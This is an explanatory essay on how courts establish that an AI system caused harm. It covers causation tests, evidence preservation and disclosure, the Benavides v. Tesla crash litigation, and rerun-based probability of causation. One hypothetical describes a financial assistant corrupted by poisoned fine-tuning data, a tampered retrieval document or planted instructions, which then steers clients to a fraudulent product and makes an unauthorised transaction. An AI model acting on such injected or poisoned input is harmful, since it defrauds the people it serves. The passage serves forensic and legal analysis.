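# Proving that an AI system caused a harm

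## What has to be proved, and why AI makes it hard

Before a court orders anyone to pay for a harm involving an AI system, it has to find a causal connection between the system and the harm. An AI system here means software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions; it may run a chatbot, a hospital scanner or a robot. The law does not treat such software as a person, so nobody can sue it. The causal connection must therefore extend to a human being or a company, usually the provider (the party that develops the system or markets it under its own name) or the deployer (the party that uses it in its own activity). Courts have few decided AI cases to follow, so they mostly apply causation rules they developed in cases about cars, drugs, factories and careless doctors.

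### The elements and the standard of proof

In a fault claim, the injured person (the claimant) accuses someone of careless or deliberate wrongdoing. EU countries typically require three elements, according to Botero Arcila's *AI Liability in Europe*: a harm, fault by the person who allegedly caused it, and a causal link between the fault and the harm. Common-law countries such as the United States and Canada count four elements because they split fault into a duty of care and a breach of that duty, but the substance is nearly the same.

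In a product liability claim, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The claimant must show that the product had a defect, meaning that it failed to provide the safety the law lets people expect, and that this defect caused the damage. For some dangerous activities the law imposes strict liability, under which it is enough that the risk materialised. Even then, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that an operator who has had to pay is likely to sue the system's supplier, so the argument about defects may only move to a second lawsuit.

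The claimant normally carries the burden of proof, so the claimant loses if the evidence leaves a necessary fact open. How convinced the court must be depends on the country, and the same evidence could succeed in one and fail in another. In American and English civil cases the standard is "more likely than not". The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction with notes on the case law, collects decisions under which a 50-50 chance is not enough, though the claimant need not eliminate every other possible cause. Continental courts often require more. German judges must normally reach a personal conviction strong enough to overcome reasonable doubt, though it need not amount to certainty.

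A threshold also makes the result all or nothing. If the likelihood that the defendant caused the loss is 60%, the claimant recovers all of it, but at 40% the claimant recovers nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) describes the alternative, proportional liability, under which the defendant pays in proportion to that likelihood, so the claimant would recover 40% of the damages in the second case.

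### The tests of causation

Under the but-for test, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defect or the wrongful act. If a delivery robot with worn brakes hits a man who jumped out in front of it, and would have hit him even with perfect brakes, the worn brakes did not cause his injury.

The but-for test gives an absurd answer when two causes are each enough on their own. California therefore uses the "substantial factor" test, under which a cause counts if a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed to the harm and its part was more than remote or trivial. If robots from two firms hit a shop window at the same instant, each fast enough to shatter it, neither firm can escape liability by arguing that the other's robot would have broken it anyway. Outside such cases, the Californian test usually gives the same result as the but-for test, which it includes.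 The Judicial Council of California cites a case in which General Motors produced evidence that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles whatever the state of the car. The court held that the company was entitled to a jury instruction on that point.

English judges have a comparable tool. They may ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage, even where its conduct alone was not a but-for cause, according to Whittaker's account in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* of a statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. In that statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), a group of barristers sets out how existing law applies to AI.

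But-for causes go back indefinitely, so the law also requires a legal cause (or proximate cause), which is a factual cause close and foreseeable enough to justify liability. If a robot collides with a woman and breaks her ankle, and lightning burns her a month later on her way to physiotherapy, the collision is a but-for cause of the burns but not a legal cause.

A superseding cause is a later event, such as another person's act, that ends the earlier party's responsibility. If a stranger lifted a stalled robot and dropped it from a footbridge onto a car, that act would probably qualify. In California the defendant has to prove a superseding cause. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must show, among other things, that a reasonable person would find the third party's conduct highly unusual or extraordinary. Ordinary carelessness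 by a third party may well not meet that standard.

Lawyers also distinguish general causation, whether a thing can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it did so in this case. If a boy who has just changed schools becomes depressed after months of daily conversation with a companion robot, the general question is whether such conversations can make children depressed, and the specific question is whether they caused his depression. In collision cases the general question rarely comes up, because nobody disputes that a moving robot can break a bone.

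### Four links

"The AI system caused my injury" is really a bundle of four claims:

1. This system produced this output or action.
2. A defect or breach produced the output.
3. The output led to the harm.
4. Nothing in between breaks the chain.

Suppose that a supermarket's delivery robot and a pedestrian collide at a street corner at dusk, and she breaks her wrist.

For link 1, she has to show that the robot drove into her, rather than that she walked into it while it stood still, and that its software was steering. If supermarket staff can take over by remote control, one of them may have been steering instead. Video would help, as would the robot's log, an automatic, time-stamped record of what it received, did and produced.

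Link 2 concerns why the robot kept going. Suppose the log records a possible obstacle with 40% confidence, and an update the month before had raised the confidence needed for braking from 30% to 50%. She would still have to prove that the new setting was a defect and that, but for the defect, the robot would have stopped in time. The new setting may have been a reasonable choice, since a robot that brakes for every shadow endangers the people behind it. And if she stepped out half a metre ahead of the robot, it would have hit her under either setting.

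Link 3 is mostly a matter for doctors. An X-ray taken that evening shows a fresh fracture, and the supermarket can argue only that the break was old or that she fell for some other reason. Link 4 would matter if the robot had merely knocked her off balance and a thief had taken advantage of that to snatch her bag, breaking her wrist. The supermarket would then argue that the thief's act was a superseding cause.

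The whole chain is less likely to be true than any one of its links. If four independent links were each 80% likely, the chain would be only about 41% likely (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Courts usually consider the elements of a claim one by one rather than multiplying their probabilities. Even so, a defendant can gain a good deal by raising moderate doubts at several points rather than a strong doubt at one.

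### Where AI weakens the chain

Opacity mainly makes link 2 hard to prove. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that in older, rule-based AI, people wrote the rules and the same input produced the same output, so an expert could look for the rule that went wrong. A modern system gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts the numbers in a large mathematical model until it fits the data. Fernández Llorca and colleagues observe that even a system's creators, with access to the code, the trained model and the data, may be unable to work out how these combine to produce a particular decision. Opacity is much less of a problem for links 1 and 3. For example, a video can show that a robot hit someone even if nobody understands the robot's neural network.

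Variation between runs also weakens link 1. A chatbot typically picks its words by a weighted random draw, so a user who kept no copy of a harmful answer may never get it again. Robots vary for other reasons. In some models the output depends on an internal state left over from earlier moments, and where the training data were thin, or the model fitted them too closely, a barely perceptible change in the input can flip the result. This happens even in "frozen" systems, which have stopped learning. At link 2, the defendant can argue that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light, which is some evidence that the failure is rare but poor evidence that it did not happen.

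When a system changes after release, it can be unclear which version was running (link 1) and whether the defect was already there when the product left the provider (link 2). The problem is most extreme in systems that keep learning in use, because two identical units can come to behave differently in different surroundings. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect safety regulators to forbid such learning wherever it could affect physical safety. Ordinary updates are a more common problem. An accident may result from an update that introduced a flaw, a provider's delay in issuing a fix, or a deployer's failure to install it, and each would involve a different breach.

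Proof is also harder because many companies may be involved. Whittaker lists the participants that the UK statement identifies in an AI supply chain, including data providers, developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), application developers, hosting suppliers and users. At link 2, the claimant may be able to show that something was wrong with the robot but not whose part was wrong, or whether the fault lay in how the parts fitted together. At link 4, each company can describe the next one's conduct as the real cause. The law eases this problem somewhat. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor stays responsible even if another person's conduct was one too, but the claimant still has to identify at least one such defendant.

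Who holds the evidence matters at every link, though least at the third, where the claimant has her own medical records. The manufacturer usually holds the logs and technical documents. A court can order it to hand them over if they exist. If nobody kept them, the but-for test may be unworkable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the UK statement, notes that it can then be impossible to establish what would have happened otherwise. English judges may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records helped create the gap in the evidence.

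### Three accidents on paper

Fernández Llorca and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave an early and unusually concrete account of these problems. Earlier studies had mainly tested legal rules, but this group asked what an expert witness could establish even if the defendant cooperated and handed over documentation, training data and logs. They invented three accidents involving technology already at the prototype or trial stage, with victims who had no contract with the provider and could not claim from an insurance scheme.

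In one example, a street-cleaning robot runs into a brightly coloured pushchair in front of a similarly coloured advertising banner and slightly injures the baby. The expert finds no pushchair in the robot's list of detected objects. The raw sensor data look normal, which suggests the sensors weren't jammed. She can therefore say that the detection failed and that the robot then drove forward, which may be enough for a preliminary case. But she cannot say why the detection failed. The banner may have camouflaged the pushchair, or vandals may have put up stickers to confuse the vision software. She also cannot rule out that the pushchair, left without its brake on, rolled into the robot.

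The second accident involves a delivery drone that comes down on a child who has run towards it, and then crashes into a parked car. What the expert can establish depends on how the engineers built the drone. If its software keeps a readable list of moving obstacles, she can check whether the child was on it. If he was not, that is evidence of a defect. If he was, she can turn to the planned route, the wind readings and the rotor speeds, and may be able to reconstruct the descent. But if a single model turns raw sensor data directly into rotor commands, no such list exists, and she has only correlations to work with.

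The third study concerns a school robot that supports autistic children and adapts to them. The robot strikes a child with darker skin whom it failed to detect, strikes an autistic child who moves unexpectedly, or makes a child dependent on it over months. Because the robot adapted in use, the provider may not have been able to foresee how it would behave, so a court may hesitate to infer a defect from the injury alone.

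The researchers concluded that lawmakers should lighten the burden on victims. They chose hypothetical cases that were meant to be hard, so the cases show where proof can fail but not how often it does. They also expect the expert to establish a "clear causal link" and exclude the alternatives, which is more than a Californian jury needs. If the pushchair went undetected, the sensor data were clean and the robot drove straight on, a jury might well find that a detection failure was the more likely explanation, even if the pushchair could have been rolling. That possibility would matter much more in a court that requires near-certainty. The case of the drone with the single opaque model is hard to prove under either standard.

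### Machine autonomy or scattered human decisions

Kim, a legal scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, thinks this description of the problem is misleading. A trained model computes its output from its input by fixed mathematical rules, and will produce the same output again if someone reproduces all the relevant conditions. The numbers inside the model result from people's choices of model, data and learning method. Kim regards what others call autonomy as automation, because somebody planned and configured the task beforehand, even though nobody intervenes while it runs. On this view, human conduct harms the victim through the AI, and humans still have control, though it is spread across a great many people.

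If that is right, courts have faced this difficulty before. When a brick falls on a passer-by, the causes include gravity, a badly built wall and the passer-by's choice of route, and courts manage to sort these out. In an AI case they would ask which act or omission was decisive and whether the person behind it was at fault, using the but-for test, proportional liability and the limits on remote harms. Kim also thinks that there are fewer likely causes than there seem to be. When a model's accuracy has decayed, a few factors, such as the training data and the training process, account for most of the decline. An expert could estimate how likely each factor is to be the cause, provided that the developers documented them and the court can see the documents.

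This is a good answer to a defendant who blames the machine, but it helps the claimant less at link 2. Even if the drone with the single opaque model is perfectly deterministic, and so would make the same mistake again under identical conditions, the expert still cannot tell which of the thousands of choices in its training produced the mistake. Looking for the responsible human also risks putting liability on someone who had very little control. Botero Arcila cites American research which found that courts tend to hold liable the person who was supervising an automated system rather than the company that designed or deployed it.

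The UK statement mostly agrees with Kim. Whittaker reports that it finds no particular difficulty in applying the but-for test to AI in general, and that it says opacity is not unique to AI. Unlike Kim, it concedes that courts may find it hard to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the existing law develops, according to A&O Shearman's summary. Kim was writing in 2023, mainly about models built for a specific task. When an agent receives only a broad goal and works out the intermediate steps itself, it is much harder to say which human decision led to the agent's harmful decision, or that anyone could have foreseen it.

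## Preserving the evidence and getting access to it

When an AI system plays a part in an accident, some of the evidence disappears within seconds, and a company that the claimant may want to sue usually holds most of the rest. The claimant's lawyer has to find out who holds the evidence, demand that they keep it, copy whatever will be lost soonest, document who handles the copies, and then ask a court to order disclosure of anything the holders refuse to hand over. A careful defendant does much the same, since its records may be the best proof that somebody else was to blame.

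### Finding the evidence and freezing it

For the delivery robot that hit a pedestrian at dusk, the search for evidence would start with the supermarket, which has the robot and any record of staff steering it remotely. The manufacturer probably has the uploaded logs, update history and training data. Shops on the corner may have camera footage, though many cameras soon overwrite it.

Hardware can be lost too, because when an insurer scraps a crashed car, the car's computer is scrapped with it. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that the lawyer Mike Nelson advised Tesla owners to ask their insurer to hold the car after a serious crash until someone has established what happened, since the insurer would probably write it off.

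The next step is a letter demanding that the other side preserve evidence. In American federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, and a letter makes that date hard to dispute. The law firm Sidley describes *Hollis v. CEVA Logistics* (2022), in which a dismissed worker wanted video of an incident on the company's premises. The judge held that the company had a duty to keep any video because it knew of the incident, had dismissed the worker for his role in it, and had received a letter from him alleging discrimination and saying the video would be relevant.

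In a preservation letter about an AI system, the lawyer should identify the exact device and time of the incident, request the logs and the software version, and ask the holder to suspend automatic deletion and keep a copy of the model as it was at that time. In the EU, the AI Act also restricts how the provider of a high-risk system may alter it before informing the authorities of a serious incident.

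The American duty to preserve evidence covers only evidence that exists. For this reason, a New York federal judge in *Walkie Check Productions v. ViacomCBS* (2023), which Sidley also summarises, refused to sanction defendants who had failed to record livestreams after the claimant warned them of a lawsuit. A provider whose system never stored the inputs behind a decision could make the same argument. Unless some other rule requires logging, a company may therefore be safer if it never kept a log than if it kept one and deleted it.

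### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers copy evidence in an "order of volatility", starting with the memory, then the disks, then the archives. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes an equivalent for AI systems, with nine layers ordered from most to least volatile. The layers mainly fit systems built on language models.

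| Layer | What it contains | Chances of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | The model's intermediate calculations, held on specialised chips | Very poor; the next request may overwrite it, and capture usually needs tools installed beforehand |
| 2. Assembled context window | Everything the model received for one answer: standing instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents | Usually gone with the request unless the operator logs it |
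| 3. Network and tool traffic | Messages in transit, including an agent's commands to other software | Only if someone was capturing traffic at the time |
| 4. Host memory | The working state of the server and the agent software | Possible in principle, but analysis tools are immature |
| 5. Serving and inference logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Good if logging was on |
| 6. Retrieval store | The documents that the system searches before it answers | Good, but the contents keep changing |
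| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved records of what an agent did and remembered | Good where the software keeps them |
| 8. Model weights and checkpoints | The trained model itself | Easy for whoever holds them, impossible for others |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and process that produced the model | Very stable, but usually only the original developer has them |

The practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if something more durable would prove more. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the first few layers survive only if someone had set up recording before the incident. They also note that the last two layers, which often explain the cause best, survive for years, but that the people who first suffer the harm can rarely get access to them.

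Nobody has evaluated this scheme on real investigations. It also ranks evidence by how fast it decays for technical reasons, but much evidence disappears because of deletion rules. A company that deletes its logs every week may do so long before anyone edits the retrieval store. In the Tesla case below, the crucial file was in durable storage when the car's software marked it for deletion.

Once investigators have a copy, they need to show that nobody has changed it. They do this with a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. For a digital file, investigators compute a hash (a short code that changes if anything in the file changes) when they copy it, store the copy where nobody can edit it, and log every transfer. This works well for fixed files such as model weights. A retrieval store or an agent's memory keeps changing, so investigators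 can only take a dated snapshot, which may differ from what the system held when the harm occurred.

### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can obtain, because that limits what the investigator can later prove.

White-box access gives the investigator the model's weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced them. Usually only the provider has this access. It can compare the weights with an earlier, trusted version, or estimate which training examples contributed most to a given behaviour.

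An investigator with grey-box access has the deployment records, such as logs, instructions, the retrieval store and agent traces, but not the model. A company that deploys somebody else's model is normally in this position. It can match up the records and rerun inputs through the parts of the system it controls.

An investigator with black-box access can observe only the system's inputs, outputs and timing. Outside regulators and injured people often start with this level of access. They can probe the system's behaviour or build a substitute model that imitates it, but findings about the substitute may not hold for the original. Investigators often have a mix of access levels. For example, they may have the weights but not the training data, or logs but not the instructions in force at the time.

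To show the effect, the two researchers invent a financial advice firm that uses an assistant built on another company's language model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Someone may have tampered with the data used to fine-tune the model (adapt it by further training), corrupted a document in the retrieval store, or planted text that the assistant treated as instructions. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be responsible.

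The provider examines its training data and links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples, which supports a high-confidence conclusion. The firm finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. It reaches a partial explanation with medium confidence. The regulator can show that the harmful advice was systematic but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it, so its confidence is low.

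The researchers chose both the incident and its solution, so the example illustrates their ranking but cannot confirm it. They also warn that the provider's methods can indicate a cause but don't automatically prove it, because the results for large models are approximate and outsiders can seldom reproduce them. The regulator's difficulty is still real, and a client with only chat transcripts would share it. Poisoned training data would point to a claim against the provider, while a weak transaction check would point to one against the firm. The provider could settle the question, but it also has the strongest reason to withhold the answer.

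### When the model changes before anyone can test it

Suppose that a week after the robot accident, the manufacturer lowers the confidence needed for braking from 50% back to 30%. The pedestrian's expert then tests the robot on the same corner, and it stops every time. Unless somebody kept a copy of the old software, the pedestrian has lost the most direct way of showing what went wrong. The manufacturer may have acted responsibly by changing a dangerous setting without waiting for the lawsuit, but the pedestrian also needed the old version to be preserved.

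The problem is worse for a chatbot or any other model that runs on the provider's servers. The user never has a copy, and the provider may replace or retire the model without announcing it. In the financial example, the regulator has only transcripts and a version name that the firm reported, and later learns that the model has changed. If it runs a test now, it cannot check that the model it is testing is the one that gave the advice. A defendant can truthfully say that the current model gives no such advice, even if the earlier one did.

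Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it. For instance, a provider might give each answer a signed code that identifies all four. The user could later prove which version had answered, and an expert could confirm that the laboratory had the same version. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but does not define such a mechanism. Attestation also would not preserve the version it identifies. If the provider had deleted that version, the claimant could prove which version gave the answer but could not test it.

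### Disclosure in the United States

A claimant who starts with just the system's outputs can get the deployment records or the model's internals only if the holders cooperate or a court compels them to hand over the evidence. In the United States, discovery allows each side to demand relevant documents, data and testimony before trial. Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has separate provisions for parties that withhold evidence and parties that lose it.

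If a party disobeys a discovery order, the judge may treat disputed facts as proven, exclude the party's evidence, strike out its defence or enter judgment against it. Judges usually reserve the most severe sanctions for cases where the party acted wilfully or in bad faith, its conduct prejudiced the other side, and a milder sanction would not be enough.

When electronic evidence is permanently lost, the judge first asks whether the party that held it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. If so, and the loss prejudices the opponent, the judge may order measures to remedy that prejudice. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or end the case, only if that party meant to deprive the opponent of it. In *Lopez v. Cardenas Markets, LLC* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada applied the ordinary "more likely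 than not" standard to requests for such sanctions.

Proving intent is often the obstacle to sanctions for lost evidence. In *Collins v. AutoZone*, a federal district judge in Nevada found that the company had failed to preserve evidence and that the loss had prejudiced the claimant, but found no intent to deprive him of it, which limited the sanctions. The claimant is also arguing about evidence he has never seen. The judge in *Hollis* observed that a party seeking sanctions lacks much of the proof largely because the other side destroyed it.

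### Disclosure under the new EU rules

Many European countries have no equivalent of American discovery. Article 9 of the European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets a common minimum for disclosure. A claimant who sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. For the pedestrian, a bystander's video and the X-ray of her wrist would probably be enough. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs the evidence to counter the claim.

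The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must weigh the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including third parties. A manufacturer could reasonably object to handing over its entire training set when the dispute is about a single braking threshold. Trade secrets do not automatically prevent disclosure, because the court can take measures to keep them confidential during and after the case, such as letting only named experts see the material.

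A court may also require a party to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This matters with AI because a defendant could otherwise comply by delivering millions of lines of sensor data that only its own engineers can read. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant may rebut the presumption.

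The European Union's rules have several gaps. They cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a robot already in use stays under the old law. They cover injury, property damage and loss of private data, so the financial firm's clients, who lost only money, could not use them. They probably do not apply to the supermarket either if it only uses the robot, and the pedestrian would need national procedure to get the supermarket's remote-control records. Article 9 also applies only once a case is before a court, and by then the volatile layers will be gone. It does not change national rules on earlier disclosure.

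### Benavides v. Tesla: the missing crash file

Almost every step described so far went wrong at some point in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a product liability case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, in Miami. The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records the facts both sides agreed on. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay in charge. On that road Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

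The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no warning of them and did not brake. It went through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

Within moments the car packed its camera and sensor data into a file, or "snapshot", and sent it to Tesla. According to *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by the *Washington Post* reporters Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. A member of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla later probably took steps to delete the copy in the central database as well.

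About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. He later testified that the technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician denied ever powering up the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day. An expert for the claimants explained that powering up the computer starts automatic processes, possibly including a software update, that can endanger the data stored on it.

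The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts that the claimants began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers under the identifiers it normally used, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court it had produced all its log data. That August, the claimants obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years.

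Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The claimants had hired a hacker known as greentheonly for his years of experience with damaged Teslas, and he objected strongly. He worked from a forensic copy instead and, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, found the deleted data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the file had been on its servers all along.

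The claimants asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat the alleged defect as proven. She refused both requests in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but was not persuaded that the company had wilfully withheld the data or deliberately tried to destroy it. By then, three months before trial, the claimants also had everything they had asked for. She ordered Tesla to pay their fees and costs for obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video made from it.

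In October 2025, a Florida state judge issued a harsher ruling in a lawsuit over a different Tesla crash, finding "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes that finding to the *Benavides* judge. Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*, and Electrek's earlier *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* confirm that it came from the state case. The earlier Electrek article reports that Tesla denied having certain test records, then produced some 123,000 pages stripped of file names and metadata. The judge still ordered only the payment of fees and costs, but warned of harsher sanctions. A European court could respond to files in that condition by requiring a usable format.

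Both sides used the recovered file. The claimants' team turned it into a video in which the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. The claimants also said that separate log data showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away. They said this proved that the car had detected the danger and given no warning. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the same video proved McGee had time to react, and that the company would never have hidden such helpful evidence.

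Even if that is true, Tesla had lost control of how jurors first heard about the file. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably affected the verdict significantly. Future claimants may not be able to recover data in the same way. According to greentheonly, Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

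### The verdict and the appeal

Before trial, Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims, but let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that Bloom responded that McGee admitted driving unsafely but had also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

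In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The 33% is Tesla's share of responsibility for a harm with two causes, not the probability that Tesla caused the crash. A one-in-three probability would have defeated the claim. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. According to Fortune (2025), the claimants had earlier offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, and Tesla refused.

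Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing in part that she should not have let the jury hear evidence about the missing data. She upheld the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her view that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court had not ruled as of 6 December 2026.

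Several organisations filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by accelerating and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The claimants had named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The business groups reply that none of these was customary in 2019, and that more sensitive braking can make a car stop for hazards that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision.

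Other supporters focus on punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that they are unavailable where a manufacturer met industry standards, worked to reduce the risks and was less to blame than a third party. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the whole judgment reversed or, failing that, punitive damages capped at three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million.

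The claimants argue that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on a road its own manual said the system was not intended for, and did too little about drivers who relied on it too heavily. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, after which he often parked briefly and switched Autopilot back on. He had already received one on the final drive. He believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

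Tesla's strongest evidence is that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, though the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found this less decisive than it sounds. The parties agreed that Autopilot stayed engaged to some degree and kept steering, but disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had switched off the automatic braking. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. If the pedal did disable the braking, the car worked as designed, and the claimants have to show that the design was unsafe. Otherwise, the failure to brake needs another explanation, and the claimants' expert never firmly said that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

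The but-for test is also a problem for the claimants. Their experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. The claimants argued that he had grown complacent because he trusted the system to watch the road. The snapshot could show what the car detected and when, but not whether he would have looked down without Autopilot. The jury had to rely on his testimony and his record of earlier warnings to decide that.

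## Rerunning the event to test what caused the output

The software's part in an event is easier to test than a person's, since no experiment could show what the driver in *Benavides* would have done without Autopilot. An expert who has the recorded inputs and the right version of the system can apply the but-for test by rerunning the system without the suspected cause and checking whether the harmful output still appears.

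### Replaying a single decision

In the delivery robot case, the suspected cause is the update that raised the confidence needed for braking from 30% to 50%. The pedestrian's expert first runs the recorded sensor data through the same software, unchanged. If the robot brakes in this rerun, unlike on the street, either the record is incomplete or the software varies from run to run, and she has to find out which before she goes on. If the rerun matches the event, she restores the 30% setting and reruns the data. If the robot now brakes, the new setting was a but-for cause of its failure to brake.

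She still has to show that the robot would have stopped in time. Once the robot slows down in the replay, the recorded footage no longer matches what its camera would have seen, so a simulation has to replace it. The manufacturer's expert can then challenge the simulation's assumptions, such as how well the tyres gripped.

One run with the suspected cause and one without it are enough only if the system always responds to the same input in the same way. A chatbot's responses can vary, so the expert has to run it many times each way and compare how often the harmful output occurs.

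### The probability of causation

Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) shows how much such a comparison can prove. It expresses the but-for test as a number called the "probability of necessity", which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both the cause and the harm occurred.

Suppose the financial advice assistant from the previous section recommends a fraudulent product to a client, who blames a corrupted document in the retrieval store. In 1,000 reruns of the client's conversation with the document in place, the assistant recommends the product 120 times, so the rate of harmful recommendations, p₁, is 12%. In 1,000 reruns without the document, it does so 30 times, so the rate, p₀, is 3%.

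Now imagine that, for each rerun with the document, the expert could also see how the same run would have gone without it. At most 30 of the 120 harmful runs would have been harmful anyway, because only 30 runs are harmful without the document at all. In at least 90 of the 120, then, the document was necessary for the harm, which is 75%. The general formula is:

probability that the cause was necessary ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

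If the rate without the document is 8% instead of 3%, the formula gives a minimum of (12 − 8)/12, or 33%. This doesn't settle whether the document caused the harm, because the true probability could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. It would be 100% if the 80 runs that are harmful without the document were all different from the 120 that are harmful with it. The document would then have caused the harm in those 120 runs and prevented it in the other 80.

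The lower bound equals the true probability if the suspected cause never prevents the harm, a condition that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The two probabilities are then exactly 75% and 33%, and the second client loses under the "more likely than not" standard. The condition is plausible for the robot, since demanding more confidence before braking can hardly make it brake at an obstacle it would otherwise have ignored. It is less plausible for the document, which might be so crude that in some runs it makes the assistant suspicious of the product. A client with a lower bound of 33% would benefit from proof that the document sometimes prevented the harm, because every such run raises the true probability above that bound.

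The floor passes 50% once the harm is more than twice as frequent with the cause as without it. Courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl regard it as a conservative version of "more likely than not", since the true probability may be higher. A court that wants near-certainty, such as a floor of 95%, would need the harm to be twenty times as frequent with the cause.

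The probability also has an upper bound, (1 − p₀)/p₁, which matters only when the harmful output is common. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds from yes-or-no outcomes to graded ones, which would suit a dispute over whether a client's loss was zero, small or ruinous.

### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if nothing else differs between the two sets of runs. Statistics from ordinary use often fail to meet this condition. If the firm had added the document in the same week as a model update, either could have caused a rise in bad advice. A replay can meet the condition if the expert, who controls what changes, changes only one thing. Deleting a document may cause the search software to replace it with another, and the test then compares two documents rather than one document with none.

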